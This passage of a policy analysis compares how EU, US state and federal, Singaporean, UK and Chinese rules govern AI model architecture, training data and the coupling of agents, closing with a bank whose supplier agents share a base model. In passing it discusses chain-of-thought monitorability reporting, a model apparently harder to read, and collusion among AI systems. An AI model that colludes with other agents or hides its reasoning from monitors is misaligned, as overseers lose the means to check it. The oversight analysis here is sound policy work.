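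The Act also sets design requirements for high-risk systems. They must log events automatically, and a person must be able to understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. The provider chooses how to meet these requirements. However, the requirements apply to each system separately, and the Act doesn't require an identifier for tracing a case from one company to another.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. It would cover a decision agent that retrains on its own past refusals, but not one with fixed weights whose refusals indirectly lower the credit scores it reads later. Broader provisions require a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with other systems, and require its provider, after release, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant".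 A regulator could use these provisions against a badly connected network, but they specify no test or limit.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools or components it builds into the system. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This should help the bank with a secretive supplier, but the two companies still decide what information is necessary, and a small bank may have to accept the supplier's view. Companies that publish free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

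None of these duties applies to the bank yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The bank could therefore buy an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without an Annex IV file, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

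### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, Annex XI of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, main design choices and training methods. They must also record the type and origin of the training data and how they selected it, which goes well beyond the public summary. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the documentation must also describe the safety testing and, where applicable, how the software components feed into each other.

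The AI Office sees this file only if it asks. It can fine a developer that refuses, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act does not ban any particular architecture. A developer would have to describe a design like the one in the Astra dispute in the file, but the AI Office could act against the design only if the developer had broken a duty or the model posed a serious risk. No US law gives a regulator comparable powers over these models.

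The developers of the largest models can show that they comply by following a code of practice that requires them to send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the model's architecture, training method and data at a high level and explain how they differ from those of the developer's earlier models. It must also mention new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or ability, and any facts that affect whether safeguards work. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that people find harder to read. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into an official filing.

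The report has three weaknesses as a place to disclose architecture changes. A "high-level" description may omit the number of loops or the depth of computation, which an outsider would need to know. The report is normally due when the developer releases the model, which is too late to influence the design. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

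The code also lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies signatories should consider. A developer can test for these in general but cannot know which other agents a bank will connect to its model.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research group Institute for Law & AI, warns that how far this duty extends depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Failures involving several companies' systems are the hardest to fit into a definition written for a single system, so they are probably the most likely to go unreported.

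### Liability for connected products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider how the product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, "including by means of inter-connection". The court must also consider the effects of any learning after release.

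Suppose a hospital links an agent that reads test results to another company's agent that suggests doses, and a misread result leads to an overdose. Under the Directive, if the maker of the dosing agent should have expected the connection, it cannot defend itself just by showing that its product worked well alone. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. A company without an audit trail would find it hard to defend itself, so the Directive gives companies a reason to keep one even where no rule requires it.

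The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

### California and New York

American states have concentrated on a few developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new model, send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and report serious incidents. The law does not require them to disclose a model's architecture, and a separate California law, AB 2013, covers disclosure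 of training data.

SB 53 can still affect design indirectly, because it holds developers to the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework set a fixed limit on how far monitorability may fall, the state's attorney general could enforce it. But developers decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

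In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

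The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The case also shows that developers have a perverse incentive to keep their frameworks vague. OpenAI is in difficulty because its framework was specific enough for an outsider to notice the missing tiers. A state could reduce this incentive by setting minimum contents for the framework, such as a monitorability test that every developer must run.

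*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53, is more favourable. It argues that AI changes too fast for governments to set detailed rules now, and that the law will produce the evidence for better ones later. It still recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The review discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Gathering evidence first is reasonable, but the law gathers little about architecture or coupling, so a regulator would learn about either slowly.

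New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties much like California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks. That consensus, if it exists, is on a management-based standard that leaves design to the developer.

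The definition of harm limits these laws further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a "single incident". An attack by one model could meet that test, but damage that builds up across thousands of connected agents over several months might not, even if the total were larger. A federal draft from June 2026 left out the phrase, which would have made the draft easier to apply to agent networks.

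### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but the proposals grew stricter during 2026. A June draft bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development, including AB 2013, for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). In July, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he had written with Democrat Lori Trahan.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. A developer with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed private assessor. The assessor could at any time see unredacted records, which should include design documents. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release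 or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The government could therefore stop a dangerous model's training partway through, but only in an emergency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a new report before releasing a model with a "substantial modification". This includes adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The rule is useful for regulating connections, because giving a model access to payment systems might qualify. But the bill excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. When many agents each play a small part, every developer could argue that its own model did not contribute materially.

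The July bill also does little to set up the office that would enforce it. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill names a new under secretary but has no section establishing the office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. This is a serious weakness in a bill that depends on technical judgement, because the specialists needed to read a frontier developer's design documents are very well paid in industry.

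Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have. The revised act relies on private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

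Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which private assessors test an advanced model and the developer needs approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The administration has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

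The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and have since published a discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Jacobs calls the Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

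One power in the draft is clearly structural. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". These inputs presumably include computing power and might include training data. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

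The bills differ most in when officials could intervene. Under the MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, officials would make their decision about a finished model. The July FRONTIER Act would give private assessors access to records during development and let the government halt the work in an emergency. Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit ordinary development before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. None of the three singles out a type of architecture, so a developer could probably release a much less readable model if it passed the tests.

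### Guidance and inquiries on agents

Singapore has issued the most direct official advice on connecting AI systems. IMDA's framework for agentic AI recommends that companies limit each agent's tools and permissions, give it an identity, name the people responsible for it, and test agents together as well as separately. The framework is voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies follow it. A legislature could make joint testing mandatory fairly easily, though it would have to specify who runs the tests when the agents come from different companies.

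In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. The initiative could supply the common identifiers and log formats that a shared audit trail needs. NIST's standards bind a company only when a law or contract refers to them, but many American firms adopt them anyway because customers expect it.

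The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission, has been running an inquiry into agents. The inquiry creates no duties, but the regulator can already enforce data protection law against companies that use agents. These powers are useful when agents pass an applicant's details from one company to another, but much less useful when two pricing agents react to each other without using anyone's personal data.

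China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, including those that work through agents. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, so the rules cover both data and architecture. But they exempt companies that use generative AI only internally, and they don't specifically address connections between different providers' agents.

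### The instruments compared

The table uses the degrees of strength from the first section: disclosure, records, conditions and bans. A dash means the instrument imposes no specific duty.

| Instrument | Architecture | Training data | Coupling | Who checks | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Records; conditions on logging and human control | Records; conditions on quality | Records of how components connect; conditions on feedback loops and resilience | The provider, then national authorities | Law, but duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
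| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Records, open to the AI Office on request | Records and a public summary | Records for models with systemic risk | AI Office | In force |
| EU code of practice | Disclosure to the AI Office | Disclosure, at a high level | Developers consider collusion and poor coordination | AI Office | In use, voluntary |
| EU Product Liability Directive | – | – | Courts consider interconnection after an injury | Courts | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
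| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer promises | Only what the developer promises | Only what the developer promises | State attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | State office and attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Assessors may read records; emergency halt | Assessors may read records | A new report after some added features | Private assessors, Commerce Department | Bill, since revised |
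| MONITOR Act | Approval of the finished model | – | – | Private assessors, federal regulator | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Limits on development inputs and pace | Possibly, as an input | – | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | – | Advice on permissions and joint testing | Nobody | In use, voluntary |
| NIST initiative | – | – | Future standards on identity and protocols | Nobody | Under way |
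| UK Information Commission inquiry | – | Existing privacy law | Existing privacy law, for shared personal data | Information Commission | Under way |
| China's generative AI rules | Explanation during an inspection | Records and lawful sources | – | Government inspectors | In force |

Training data is subject to the most legal duties now in force, probably because a company can list its sources without a new method of measurement. For architecture, the general-purpose part of the AI Act matters most today because the AI Office can already demand the design file. The office has no standard way to assess that file, and a depth figure or monitorability score would help.

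Coupling has the weakest entries. The strictest duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and has not yet taken effect. The other binding rules apply only to the largest models, only after an injury, or only where personal data is involved. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act also have thresholds that exclude nearly every company that would build agents for a bank. A supplier can cause a serious failure with a small model if twenty lenders depend on it, so a rule on coupling needs a threshold based on the number and importance of the decisions that depend on a component, rather than on training computation or revenue.

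### Three suppliers in two countries

Suppose an Irish bank builds its own decision agent and connects it to agents from three suppliers. An Irish company supplies the scoring agent, and two Californian companies supply the intake and fraud agents. All three suppliers built their agents from Larch, whose weights anyone can download, but none knows about the others. The bank relies on the fraud agent to compare each payslip with the intake agent's summary, so a misread salary gets through only if both agents misread the same payslip.

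In the suppliers' own tests, each agent misreads 1% of payslips. If the errors were independent, both agents would misread the same payslip in 0.01% of cases, or about 5 of the bank's 50,000 applications a year. If 30% of the errors have a common cause in Larch, both would misread the same payslip in about 0.3% of cases (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.01%), or about 150 applications a year. The bank's safeguard would then be about thirty times weaker than it appears, even though each supplier's test result is accurate.

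It is hard to find anyone with a duty to discover this. The scoring supplier will have to document its own system under Annex IV from December 2027. The fraud supplier won't have to, because the Act's list of high-risk credit uses leaves out financial fraud detection. The intake supplier can argue that reading payslips is only a preparatory task, which would also put it outside the high-risk rules. Neither Californian company trains models large enough for SB 53 to apply, and none of the federal bills is likely to cover them. The maker of Larch has to document its model but has no list of who downloaded it.

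The bank has the broadest responsibility. It is the provider of the decision agent, so from December 2027 it will have to document how the components feed into each other and agree with its suppliers on the information it needs. However, the Act doesn't specify when several connected agents count as one system, so the bank might treat its own agent as the system and the others as outside services, and document much less. Even full documentation doesn't have to include a test of whether the agents fail together.

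Irish banks also have duties under DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms that has applied since January 2025. The bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers and assess the risk of relying too heavily on any one of them. The register would show three separate companies. If they ran Larch on its maker's computers, the maker might appear as a subcontractor, but downloading a model creates no subcontract. So the bank could follow DORA carefully and still believe its suppliers were independent.

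Under EU data protection law, an applicant can already ask for a person to review a fully automated refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A review might correct the salary in one case, but the loan officer would have little reason to suspect errors in the other 149.

Nobody clearly has a duty to find out what the suppliers' agents have in common and test whether they fail together. Such a duty could have two parts. Every supplier of an agent used in loan decisions, wherever it is based, would tell the bank which base model and version the agent is built on and give notice before changing either. The bank would then test all the agents for shared errors, and repeat the test after each change. An exemption for fraud detection or preparatory tasks should not remove the supplier's part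 of the duty, because in this case the agents doing those two tasks are the ones whose shared errors defeat the check.

The bank could enforce much of this through its contracts, since a foreign supplier that wants its business would have to agree. A small bank may lack the bargaining power, which is a good reason to put the duty into law. Suppliers may object that the name of their base model is a trade secret. They could instead give the name to the financial supervisor, which would tell the bank only that two of its agents share a base model. The supervisor would also see which other banks' agents come from Larch, and could warn all of those banks when one finds a defect.
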